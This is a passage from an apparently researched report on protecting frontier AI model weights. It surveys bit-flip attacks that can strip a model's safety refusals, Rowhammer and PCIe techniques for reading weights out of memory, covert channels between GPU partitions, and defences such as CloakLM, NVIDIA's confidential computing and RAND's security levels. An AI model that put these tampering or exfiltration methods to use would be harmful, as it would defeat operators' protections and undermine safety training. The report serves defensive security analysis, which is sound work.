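Some recent attacks aim to work without knowing the weights. *Invisible Hands* assumes that the attacker knows only the model's architecture, for example when a hospital runs a known design with private weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) pursues the same goal for networks in low-precision formats such as INT8. If such methods worked well on large models, keeping the weights secret would offer less protection, but the published results on the largest models still come from attackers who have a copy of the model.

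No one has published an attack of this kind on a model as large as today's frontier models. Llama 3 70B has about a tenth as many weights as Mistral's 675-billion-weight model and a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. The number of flips needed did not grow with model size between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, so there is no sign yet that size would protect a larger model. But a frontier model is spread across many GPUs, and the attacker would have to reach the right one.

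### Checking and hardening the weights

The most direct defence is to compare the weights in memory with the originals. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from all the data, would reveal even one flipped bit. Xu and colleagues say that scanning billions of weights this way takes too much computation to be practical, but they had phones and other small devices in mind. Their objection seems much weaker in a data centre, where a GPU already reads weights from its memory many times a second to produce text. A full check every few minutes would probably take little of its time.

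The operator would also have to keep the original fingerprint and the checking program out of the attacker's reach, since someone who controls the host could fake the result. If the check runs every few minutes, an altered model can answer harmful requests in between. RADAR, a 2021 defence cited in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, closes this gap by checking small groups of weights each time the network runs. In tests on ResNet-18, it caught an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips and restored most of the accuracy by setting the damaged groups to zero. To keep overhead low, it stores only two check bits per group, so an attacker who knew the scheme might find flips that it misses.

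A check on the weights also misses changes to other data. When many users' prompts begin with the same text, a server can process that text once and reuse the stored result, called the KV cache. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* simulates single bit flips in this shared cache and proposes a separate integrity check for it.

Defences that look for abnormal numbers have done poorly against attackers who know about them. Coalson and colleagues forced every weight back into its layer's original range before each answer, which cut their attack's success on three models from 87 to 10 percent. When they used only flips that kept weights within that range, success rose to 70 percent. Software that prompted the model to consider the user's intentions before answering cut success from 89 to 8 percent, but it returned to 89 percent when the researchers chose new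 flips with that software in place. Hong and colleagues cut the share of vulnerable weights in one image model from 47 to 3 percent by limiting the values that pass between layers. Such limits made no difference in language models, probably because large values are normal there and the limits have to be loose.

Protecting only the most sensitive part of a model does not stop these attacks either. SBFA (Guo and colleagues) excluded the component of Llama 3.1 8B that held most of the bits that ruin the model when flipped, and still found 18 others, mostly in the neighbouring layer. TFL protected the final layer of Qwen3-8B, and the attack still succeeded, though it needed 17 flips instead of 3 in INT8 and 5 instead of 4 in BF16.

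Some newer defences change the model or repair it after bits have flipped. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) proposes a way to make language models more resistant to bit flips without retraining them, which would remove a major drawback of the 2019 remedies. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes how to find damaged weights and restore a model's performance. Reloading the model is simpler, so locating the damage is mainly useful for working out what happened.

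Developers can also test how fragile a model is before they release it. Fragility varies widely among models of similar size. In BF16, Guo and colleagues found 8 bits in Qwen2.5-7B and 52 in Llama 3.1 8B that could each ruin the model's MMLU score. They suspect the architecture and training data but did not identify the cause. A test that measures only lost accuracy would miss an attack like PrisonBreak, which barely affects ordinary scores. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* argues for also checking how outputs change across many inputs, because the pattern can reveal or hide an attack. Tests of a model with safety training should also check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

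## Reading weights out of memory and off the bus, 2019 to 2026

Stealing a model means reading out trillions of bits, whereas flipping a single bit can be enough to tamper with one. Since 2019 researchers have published several ways to read data that a program is not supposed to reach. They vary widely in how much they recover, how accurately and how fast. The slowest reads about one bit every three seconds, while the fastest copies a GPU's whole memory in under a minute. Most of the tests used models thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and some of the attacks recover no weights.

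### Reading bits with Rowhammer

Rowhammer can reveal data as well as change it, because whether a cell flips depends partly on the data in the cells around it. In 2019 Kwong, Genkin and colleagues used this to read memory in an attack called *RAMBleed*. A cell whose charge stands for 1 tends to lose it when the cells directly above and below hold 0, but not when they hold 1. An attacker can therefore hammer memory in their own program, see whether a bit there flips, and infer the victim's neighboring bits. The victim's data never changes, so comparing it with a clean copy would not reveal the attack.

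Kwong and colleagues tried this on a desktop PC with an Intel processor and 8 GB of DDR3 memory. Their target was a 2,048-bit signing key held by OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. They spent 34 hours finding enough bits that would flip in useful places. They then read 4,200 bits, about two thirds of the key material in memory, at 0.31 bits per second with 82 percent accuracy. The parts of this kind of key are mathematically related, so a laptop could correct the errors and fill in the missing bits in about three minutes.

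The method read 3 to 4 bits per second with 90 percent accuracy against a simpler test program. It also worked on a server with ECC memory, at 0.64 bits per second and 73 percent accuracy. ECC repairs the flipped bit, but the repair takes so much longer than a normal read that the attacker can tell it happened. Encrypting the memory stops the attack, because the attacker then reads only encrypted bits.

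Weights lack the mathematical relations that made it possible to recover the key despite errors. If each bit has an 82 percent chance of being right, only about one 8-bit weight in five would be read correctly. Speed is a much bigger obstacle. At 0.31 bits per second, reading a terabyte would take about 820,000 years, or about 80 years if the thief attacked ten thousand machines holding the same weights at once. The attack also relied on OpenSSH reloading its key for each connection, whereas serving software loads the weights once.

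A slow leak is a more serious threat to the keys that protect the weights than to the weights themselves. An encryption key is often only 256 bits long, and anyone who has it can decrypt a stolen copy of the weights. Kwong and colleagues advise programs to wipe keys from memory immediately after use, since their method cannot accurately read data that stays there for less than one refresh interval (64 milliseconds by default).

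### Recovering part of a model and training the rest

*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) used the same effect to steal weights. It needed only one copy of the victim's data, whereas RAMBleed worked best with two, and it read from hundreds or thousands of memory pages in each round. The target models were small image classifiers running on a desktop PC with 4 GB DDR3 modules. One of them, VGG-11, has about 132 million eight-bit weights, or 1.06 billion bits.

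Each round typically yielded only one or a few bits per page. A four-kilobyte page holds 4,096 eight-bit weights, so at one bit per page per round, reading only the top bit of every weight would take about 4,000 rounds.

Rakin and colleagues therefore used the stolen bits as a guide for training a substitute model. The top bit of an 8-bit weight gives its sign, and each further bit halves the range of possible values. During training they fixed the weights they knew completely, kept the partly known ones within their possible range, and let the others vary freely. The substitute scored above 90 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting small images into ten categories. The attacker had to know the model's architecture and have up to 10 percent of its training data.

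For a small classifier this is close to a full theft, because anyone with a gaming graphics card can do the training. It would help much less against a frontier model, because training is the main expense a thief hopes to avoid, and stealing a tenth of the model's training data would be a large theft in itself. Partial leaks might still make the training cheaper, but the savings can't be estimated from the DeepSteal experiments on image classifiers.

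### Listening to the bus

An attacker who can observe the wires between chips doesn't have to infer bits one at a time. According to Gu and colleagues, two studies from 2020 and 2021 reconstructed neural networks by monitoring the memory and PCIe buses. The two studies recovered very different information.

*DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) recovered a network's architecture, meaning its layers and how they connect. Jain and colleagues group it with attacks that reveal only coarse properties such as a model's size or design. The architecture is worth far less than the weights, because a thief who has only the architecture must still train the model from scratch, and developers of open models already publish theirs.

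*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) recovered the weights themselves. According to Jain and colleagues, a device on the PCIe link recorded the packets sent between the CPU and the GPU, and the reconstructed networks were exact copies. The packets were unencrypted and included the memory address of the data they carried. Layers crossed the link in the order the network uses them, and each occupied one continuous block of GPU memory. The attacker ran no software on the victim's machine and left no trace in its logs. The networks were image classifiers, much smaller than today's language models, but the method copies data as fast as the machine sends it, so a larger model would not slow it down much.

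A thief would face practical limits with a frontier model. Jain and colleagues found that traffic on the link peaked at 6 gigabytes per second while a language model's weights loaded, then stayed low while the model was in service. A device fitted after loading would therefore capture mostly prompts and answers until the next restart. Each GPU usually has its own link, so a device on one link would capture only that GPU's share of the weights. CC mode encrypts the link, which Gu and colleagues say makes this kind of reconstruction harder.

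### Leaks that contain no weights

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that one program could read data that another had left behind in a GPU's local memory, a small working area that some GPUs did not clear between programs. They used this to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. They found the fault in GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, among others, but not in NVIDIA's. The fault did not expose the GPU's main memory, where the weights are stored.

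Other leaks cross the partitions created by NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature. MIG divides a server GPU among several customers and is meant to give each one separate processors and a separate path to memory. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found that the partitions still shared one component, a store of recent page-table look-ups. A program in one partition can push another partition's entries out of this store, which slows that partition's memory accesses. Two programs can use these delays to send each other data.

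Zhang and colleagues sent data between two customers' partitions on a commercial cloud service at 31,000 bits per second with about 99.8 percent accuracy. The speed fell to about 25,000 bits per second when the sending partition was also training a neural network. This is a covert channel, so the attacker must already have planted a sending program on the victim's side and can steal only what that program can read.

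*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes two more such channels on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines a CPU and a GPU. The faster one carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5 percent errors, or 15,500 with about 5 percent. Without a planted sender, a program in one partition could still identify the language model running in another with roughly 90 percent accuracy and estimate the length of its prompts to within 4.6 tokens on average. NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue because the leaked information was coarse. That seems fair for weight theft, since knowing which model is running does not reveal its weights.

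### How long a terabyte takes

The table applies the published rates to one terabyte of weights.

| Method | Published rate | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer reading of an OpenSSH key, DDR3 | 0.31 bits per second | about 820,000 years |
| Rowhammer reading, ECC memory | 0.64 bits per second | about 400,000 years |
| Rowhammer reading, best laboratory rate | 3 to 4 bits per second | 63,000 to 85,000 years |
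| Covert channel between GH200 partitions | 8,500 bits per second | about 30 years |
| Covert channel between A100 partitions | 31,000 bits per second | about 8 years |
| Direct copy of GPU memory over PCIe | 48 gigabytes in 45 seconds | about 16 minutes |

Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight would halve these times but would not change the conclusion for the slow methods. The covert channels would also need a planted program with access to the weights, and a thief who had one would probably look for a faster way to copy the weights out.

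The last rate, from Jain and colleagues, applies to an attacker who can already read GPU memory directly. It is more than 200,000 times the rate of the fastest covert channel, so gradual improvements are unlikely to make the slow methods useful for stealing a large model. A single flaw that gives direct access, like the one behind GPUBreach, is a much greater danger.

A thief with direct access is limited by network speed. Sending out a terabyte takes about two hours at one gigabit per second, but would take about three months if the operator capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second.

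### Scrambling the layout

A raw copy of GPU memory contains a model's weights but no record of which bytes belong to which layer. In June 2026 Jain and colleagues tested whether this prevents a thief from rebuilding the model. They used vLLM, a common program for serving language models, on an L40S, an NVIDIA server card with GDDR6 memory (their paper calls it HBM). By default, vLLM placed more than 90 percent of a model's data in unbroken stretches of physical memory. The simulated thief knew the architecture and one correct answer from the model, and tried different orders of the stretches until the rebuilt model gave that answer. This recovered models of up to 11 gigabytes within about eight hours. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, is larger than that, at 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format.

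Their defence, CloakLM, shuffles the order in which layers load and scatters each layer's two-megabyte pages around the GPU's memory. It also fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow anyone copying data over it. Scattering the pages reduced the share of data in unbroken stretches to about 2 percent, and the same search then failed to rebuild even 64 megabytes in eight hours. Sixty-four megabytes is 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 10³⁵ orders, so trying them all is infeasible.

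With the defense in place, Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in answering on models with 8 to 30 billion weights, but loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, and scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. An operator can repeat the scattering while the model runs, with negligible effect if it happens no more than about once every thousand passes through the model.

The meaningless traffic raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. This gives little protection when the weights stay in memory for weeks, because copying a terabyte at the slower rate would still take only about three hours, roughly as long as sending it over a one-gigabit connection.

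To test CloakLM against listening on the bus, Jain and colleagues recorded the data transfers in software and replayed them as PCIe traffic, instead of using a real device. Without the defence, they rebuilt a small two-way classifier that kept its accuracy of about 90 percent. With the layers shuffled, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the same as guessing. But shuffling hides only the order of the weights and leaves their values readable, so a thief who expected it might do better. The researchers accept that attackers may adapt, and describe their goal as raising the cost of theft. They would count the defence a success if rebuilding a stolen model cost more than training an equivalent one, which an eight-hour search cannot show.

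CloakLM's threat model trusts the machine that runs the model, including its operating system and drivers. It considers attacks from other machines on the network, other customers' GPUs on the same high-speed connection, and people with physical access to the hardware. Its weak point is the evidence that other machines could obtain a raw copy of GPU memory. Jain and colleagues credit TunneLs with showing that an outside machine can copy this memory at high speed using idle capacity on the PCIe link. But the attack Zhang and colleagues present is the covert channel between partitions, and the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes it the same way.

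The confusion probably comes from an appendix where Zhang and colleagues describe a tool that copies all of a GPU's memory over PCIe. They built it by modifying NVIDIA's driver, to study how the GPU organises its page tables. Someone who can modify the driver on the machine running the model has the powers of a host operator, and CloakLM is not designed to stop host operators. The CloakLM experiments therefore show what a thief could do with a raw copy of the memory, but not that an outsider could get one.

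The appendix tool also shows a limit of the scattering. Zhang and colleagues found the GPU's page tables in their copies of its memory, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a thief who can read the page mappings can defeat their defence. Scattering therefore probably protects less against a copy of a GPU's entire memory than against a partial one. CloakLM's overhead is low enough to make it worth adding, but it doesn't replace encrypting the PCIe link or controlling who can change the driver.

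## Confidential computing on AI accelerators, 2023 to 2026

Confidential computing (CC) mode is the main commercial defence against host operators, whom CloakLM is not designed to stop. NVIDIA introduced it on its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, in early access in July 2023 and for general use in February 2024. It encrypts main memory and the traffic to the GPU, and it closes the other routes into GPU memory. If an attacker gets around these barriers, the weights are safe only if GPU memory is also encrypted, and sources disagree about whether it is.

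### How a session starts

A GPU in CC mode works only with a CPU that can run confidential virtual machines, which means one with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The CPU gives each virtual machine its own temporary key, which the memory controller uses to encrypt that machine's private memory. The hypervisor can still start and stop the virtual machine, but it can read only encrypted data. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), recommends SEV-SNP, the newer version of AMD's feature, because it also protects private memory against tampering.

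Gu and colleagues point out that this virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU, and that it has full power to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into it therefore also defeats the GPU's protection, which is why published attacks on CPU memory encryption matter even for weights that spend most of their time on a GPU.

The GPU goes through its own secure boot. The host's operator first switches on CC mode, which takes effect the next time the GPU resets. A boot program fixed in the chip checks that NVIDIA signed the first piece of firmware, and on some boards a separate controller checks it too. Each stage then checks the next one before running it. The driver supplies some of the firmware from unprotected memory, but the GPU verifies its signature before using it. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents any change to it until the next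 reset. The GPU should therefore not run firmware that the operator has altered.

Next, the driver inside the virtual machine and a small processor on the GPU establish a shared secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which works even if others can read the messages. On an H100, they derive 44 separate keys from this secret. Thirty-two are for the copy engines, the units that move large blocks of data such as weights. Each direction of travel has its own keys, and the operating system and ordinary programs use separate keys.

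The GPU also puts most of its memory in a protected region behind a firewall. Normally a host administrator can read and write GPU memory and control registers directly over PCIe. Gu and colleagues tested how much of this access remained in CC mode by reading an H100's entire 16-megabyte register window, four bytes at a time. About 8 percent of the reads returned a nonzero value without CC mode, compared with 0.02 percent, or 1,042 fields, with it. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what all 1,042 fields do, and Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain them.

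Once a program on the GPU has used the protected region, the firewall also stops it from accessing memory outside, so it cannot write the weights somewhere the host can read. CC mode disables the debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. The server's remote-management chip, which normally gives technicians access to everything in the machine, can read only basic information about the card's health.

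The user still needs evidence that all this has happened, and attestation provides it. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs its attestation report, which contains 64 records of cryptographic hashes. A verification program in the virtual machine then

- checks a chain of certificates from that signing key up to NVIDIA's own, using its own copy of the last one so that a compromised driver cannot substitute another;
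- asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked;
- downloads the expected hashes from another NVIDIA service and compares them with the report.

If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready. The GPU accepts programs only after that. The CPU produces a separate report on the virtual machine. NVIDIA describes a version for containers, a lighter way of packaging software. Like Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, this version releases the model's decryption key only after attestation succeeds.

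A successful attestation shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA approved, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. Attestation also relies on certificates, expected hashes and revocation notices that NVIDIA itself issues.

The weights can now cross the PCIe link to the GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can also read. The driver encrypts each block with 256-bit AES-GCM before putting it there, and the GPU copies the block into its protected region and decrypts it. Each block carries a tag that only a holder of the key can compute, so decryption fails if anyone has changed the data. Both ends also use a counter in every encryption, so decryption fails if an attacker resends an old block. When the session ends, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory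 before the host can read it again.

### From one GPU to a whole rack

A frontier model needs many GPUs, but CC mode at first covered only one per virtual machine. For Hopper, NVIDIA addressed this with Protected PCIe mode, which gives one virtual machine all eight H100 or H200 GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. In this mode, the GPUs exchange data unencrypted over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, according to the August release notes for CC mode (NVIDIA, 2025).

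In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether a physical attacker could read data sent over NVLink. A respondent said yes, but that equipment able to decode NVLink is hard to obtain, and that the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might cause errors the user would notice. The respondent called the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". The gap matters less for weight theft because weights stay in each GPU's memory once they have loaded. The traffic during service is mostly intermediate results, which reveal more about users' conversations than about the weights.

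Protected PCIe mode also could not replace its encryption keys during a session. The longer a key stays in use, the more encrypted traffic an eavesdropper can collect to try to break it. NVIDIA told users to restart the virtual machine to get new keys, which for a large model means reloading all the weights.

The next generation, Blackwell, has circuits for encrypting NVLink, but customers could not use them right away. Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted groups of up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, while NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still listed support for only one GPU per virtual machine. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported that eight-GPU systems with the B200, a Blackwell server GPU, worked with driver version 590. By June 2026 researchers were running benchmarks on such a system.

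Direct encrypted access has taken longer still. It would let a GPU that has passed attestation read the virtual machine's private memory itself, while hardware at both ends of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic. This would remove the staging buffer and the copying it requires. Programmers would also no longer have to decide which data to encrypt, a step where Gu and colleagues see a risk that they will miss some. But the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. Gu and colleagues found that driver 590 still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux gained its first support for the new method only in February 2026.

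Even eight GPUs cannot hold the largest models in memory. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight have about 1.46 terabytes, slightly less than the 1.56 terabytes Kimi K3 takes up. Spreading a model over several servers is awkward in confidential computing (CC) mode, because NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list the feature that lets network cards read GPU memory directly as incompatible with CC mode.

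NVIDIA's third generation, Vera Rubin, addresses this by protecting a whole rack, which NVIDIA describes as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs with protected connections between them. The company launched it at the CES trade show in January 2026, and partners were due to sell it from the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Outside researchers have had little time to examine it.

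On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA added Confidential Bare Metal, aimed at developers of frontier models. According to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, it lets them run sensitive work on dedicated servers that belong to other companies. The laboratory controls and checks the whole server instead of renting a virtual machine on it, and NVIDIA aims to keep the owner of the building and hardware from reading the model. This fits how many laboratories use rented data centres better than the older modes did.

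### Other companies' accelerators

Academic designs for confidential GPUs came before commercial products. Graviton (2018) proposed changes to the GPU's command processor, but its designers could test it only in emulation because they could not alter NVIDIA's hardware. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's confidential GPU as the first commercial one.

AMD's best-known contribution is SEV-SNP, a CPU feature that protects the virtual machine in many NVIDIA systems. Its extension SEV-TIO is meant to let devices such as GPUs read that machine's memory directly. Much less is public about protection inside AMD's own Instinct accelerators. In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models on its own TPU chips in an environment that Google says its staff cannot look into. Amazon's Trainium accelerators run in servers built on its Nitro system, in which dedicated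 control hardware is meant to prevent Amazon's staff from logging in. Google and Amazon each design the chips and operate the machines, so a laboratory that rents them has to trust one company for both. With an NVIDIA GPU in a rented data centre, the company that signs the attestation report is usually different from the one that could tamper with the server.

### Which data is encrypted

Confidential computing (CC) mode uses encryption and a firewall. Encryption protects data even from someone who obtains the stored bits, while a firewall leaves the data readable and blocks only requests that come by the routes it covers. This difference matters most for the GPU's own memory.

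The white paper's account of the H100 fits Gu and colleagues' statement that GPU memory holds plaintext, since it describes data being decrypted when it arrives in the GPU's protected memory. But it also mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". On its own, this phrase suggests that the GPU's memory is encrypted too, but it could equally refer to the keys for traffic in and out of that memory.

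It is less clear whether the Blackwell B200 encrypts weights in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that weights stay encrypted at all times, including in GPU memory. Jain and colleagues take the opposite view in their paper on CloakLM. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not test security. They list copies over PCIe, the command channel and NVLink as places where encryption slows the system, but not traffic between the GPU and its HBM. They also found that the GPU's arithmetic, which reads HBM constantly, ran no slower in confidential computing mode. That result is weak evidence either way, because encryption circuits could be fast enough to cause no slowdown.

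NVIDIA states in its release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a card with GDDR memory, encrypts its traffic with "external video memory DRAM". The entries for the H100 and B200 contain no such line, so the B200's HBM is probably unencrypted, although NVIDIA never says so plainly in its white paper or release notes. The difference is probably because a probe can reach the wires to GDDR chips much more easily than those to HBM.

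| Product | CPU–GPU link | GPU–GPU link | GPU's own memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, one GPU | Encrypted | Not in use | HBM, firewall only |
| H100 and H200, eight GPUs | Encrypted | Unencrypted | HBM, firewall only |
| B200 | Encrypted | Encrypted | HBM, firewall; encryption not stated, probably absent |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Encrypted | Not in use | GDDR, encrypted |
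| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | HBM, protected; encryption not public |

VentureBeat reported that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack encrypts "every bus", which, taken literally, would include the connection to HBM. NVIDIA's product page says only that the system protects GPU memory, and a firewall without encryption would be enough to make that true.

The encryption on the RTX PRO 6000 is meant to keep data in memory secret, but the release notes don't mention any check that data read from memory matches what the GPU wrote. Google considers such a check necessary for encryption to help against Rowhammer.

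### What NVIDIA sets out to stop

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's threat model covers "Software attacks", "Basic physical attacks" (such as using a device to eavesdrop on a connection), "Software rollback attacks" (reinstalling an old version with known flaws), "Cryptographical attacks", and "Data rollback and replay attacks". It excludes "Sophisticated physical attacks" and "Denial of service attacks".

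Much depends on which attacks count as "basic." One of NVIDIA's stated goals is to prevent attackers from learning anything from PCIe or DDR memory by using interposers, small circuit boards inserted into a connection. For DDR memory, NVIDIA relies on the CPU makers' encryption, which researchers have since defeated with interposers. Gu and colleagues classify opening the package to probe its internal wiring or HBM as a sophisticated attack. The white paper doesn't specify whether tapping an unencrypted NVLink connection is basic or sophisticated.

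The threat model excludes denial of service, including an operator cutting off the network or electricity. This exclusion matters little for weight theft, because shutting a machine down does not reveal its weights, and resetting the GPU destroys the keys. It matters more to a company whose customers rely on the service.

### What the host can still see

NVIDIA added CC mode to a large body of existing software in which the driver and the GPU communicate by several routes, and each route needed its own protection. Gu and colleagues identified six routes and checked them on an H100 by recording what the driver did and inspecting the memory that the host can read. They tested one GPU with an AMD processor and two driver versions, 550 and 570, so their findings may not hold for Blackwell or for groups of GPUs.

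The most serious finding is that the driver encrypts the contents of the commands it sends to the GPU's management processor but leaves their metadata in plaintext, including the markers that show which command comes next. A hostile host can watch these markers to follow the GPU's activity, and can sometimes infer a command's type. By changing the markers, it could also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the metadata too.

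The other findings are smaller.

- The time that the managing processor takes to copy data depends on the amount. In 4,394 recorded transfers, blocks of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than blocks of 256 bytes or fewer, so an observer could estimate sizes.
- The commands that wipe GPU memory carry signatures, which prevents forgery, but the host can read them. The signal that reports the end of a wipe has no protection.
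- The queue for one set-up channel lies in unprotected memory. Someone could try to redirect it to false commands, but the GPU checks signatures and would probably reject them.
- The host can see when the GPU records a memory error. Such errors are rare, so this reveals little.

Weights take the sixth route, through CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs, whose main components are closed-source. Gu and colleagues could see CUDA fetching the right keys and calling encryption functions but could not check every step, so they recorded the route's security as unknown. Asad and Grunseid independently counted 17,505 decryption calls, covering 8.44 GiB, while a GPU sent 8.25 GiB of data back to the CPU. This is about what one would expect if every byte were encrypted.

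None of these leaks exposes the weights. Gu and colleagues write in their conference slides that the protection "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". The changes to command order are more concerning than the leaks because they give a host some influence over a GPU it is not supposed to control, though the researchers did not show that this leads to theft.

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, and their paper mentions no reply. According to the paper, recent drivers have two separate keys for wiping memory instead of sharing one with another channel, but it does not link this change to the report. One of the two new keys was still unused, and Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA may later use it to encrypt the wiping commands.

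### What it costs to run

Asad and Grunseid found that the extra delay from CC mode, which Jain and colleagues had put at 10 to 20 percent, depends mostly on the software. They compared runs with and without CC mode on the same server, with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors. With well-configured software, a language model answered users only about 1 to 3 percent more slowly. Standard software with default settings lost 30 to 40 percent of its speed. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have a reason to prefer low numbers. But they explain where the time goes, which makes their result more credible than NVIDIA's unexplained "up to 98%" of normal speed.

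Confidential computing doesn't slow the GPU's arithmetic, because the data is in plaintext once it reaches the GPU. The delay comes from sending commands from the CPU to the GPU through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to each command. Producing one token can take around 180 commands. In a simplified test, sending them one at a time made each step 2.4 times slower, while bundling them into a single command reduced the slowdown to 4 percent. The slowdown on a real server running a model with nine billion weights was between these two, with throughput dropping from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179.

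The other large loss of speed comes from the GPU sitting idle. Serving software normally starts the next step while the GPU is still sending back the last token, but CC mode forces the software to wait for the encrypted copy. A model with eight billion weights lost 34 to 39 percent of its speed this way. Modified software that moves the copying to a separate process brought the loss close to zero on a model with 72 billion weights.

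NVLink encryption slows communication between GPUs, and software cannot remove the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid measured 10 to 18 percent less bandwidth and about four times the delay for small messages, although a reply on NVIDIA's forum had predicted no slowdown because Blackwell encrypts at nearly full line speed. The effect on a model's speed depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, ran 1.5 percent slower on four GPUs and about 3 percent slower on eight when generating long answers. With 256-token answers it ran about 14 percent slower, because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, which takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

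These percentages are approximate. Losses ranged from about 1 to nearly 5 percent across runs of the same eight-GPU test, and Asad and Grunseid estimate an error of about two percentage points in either direction for a single run. They did not measure attestation time, virtual machine startup time, or traffic between servers, which frontier models often need.

Loading the weights is far slower in CC mode. Data reached the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second, compared with 51.6 without CC mode, so loading 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 29 seconds instead of two. This delay occurs only when the model starts.

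CC mode slows training more than inference. Two models with 41 and 43 billion weights trained 10 to 13 percent more slowly on eight GPUs, entirely because traffic between the GPUs was encrypted. That slowdown is expensive for a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But the weights are in GPU memory throughout the run, so a laboratory that uses CC mode only for the finished model leaves them without that protection during training.

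On the B200, the slowdown from CC mode is no longer a strong reason to leave it off for models that mostly write long answers. The larger obstacles may be that operators still have to adapt their serving software, give up some profiling tools and use GPU configurations that NVIDIA supports.

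## The first security levels for model weights, 2024

In May 2024, soon after NVIDIA released CC mode for general use, two organisations proposed confidential computing as a defence for the weights of frontier models. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and included confidential computing in them. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for accelerators that would let only approved hardware decrypt a model. Both organisations described the technology as immature, but their plans depended on it improving.

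### How RAND built the levels

Some AI companies had already promised stronger security for more capable models, but RAND found that their policies did not yet specify concrete measures. RAND wanted to give companies and governments a common way to describe how well a model's weights are protected.

Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, and four more used to. The others were government national security staff, people from the security industry and specialists in insider threats.

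The team first sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, from amateurs to the most capable states. It then listed 38 routes to the weights, including stolen passwords, bribed employees and wiretaps. It included most routes because it found that someone had used them against a real system. It relied on the experts' judgement for a few new or secret techniques.

The experts then estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed by each route in a single operation. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with basic security. Most commented on only a minority of the routes, and the published scores are roughly the centre of the experts' opinions, not a calculated average.

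Finally, RAND put each defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it stops. RAND also adjusted the lists after further discussion, so this rule doesn't explain every placement. But it ties the levels to what experts believed attackers could do in 2024, so if an attack becomes cheaper, the defence against it belongs at a lower level.

### The attacker each level should stop

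| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and people who attack targets at random | Encryption of stored weights; access control |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | No sharing of machines with other organisations; software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy |
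| SL4 | Standard operations by intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights only in an isolated network or in special-purpose secure hardware |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Layers are independent if each should hold even when all the others have failed. SL4 requires four because a state may know of dozens of undisclosed software flaws.

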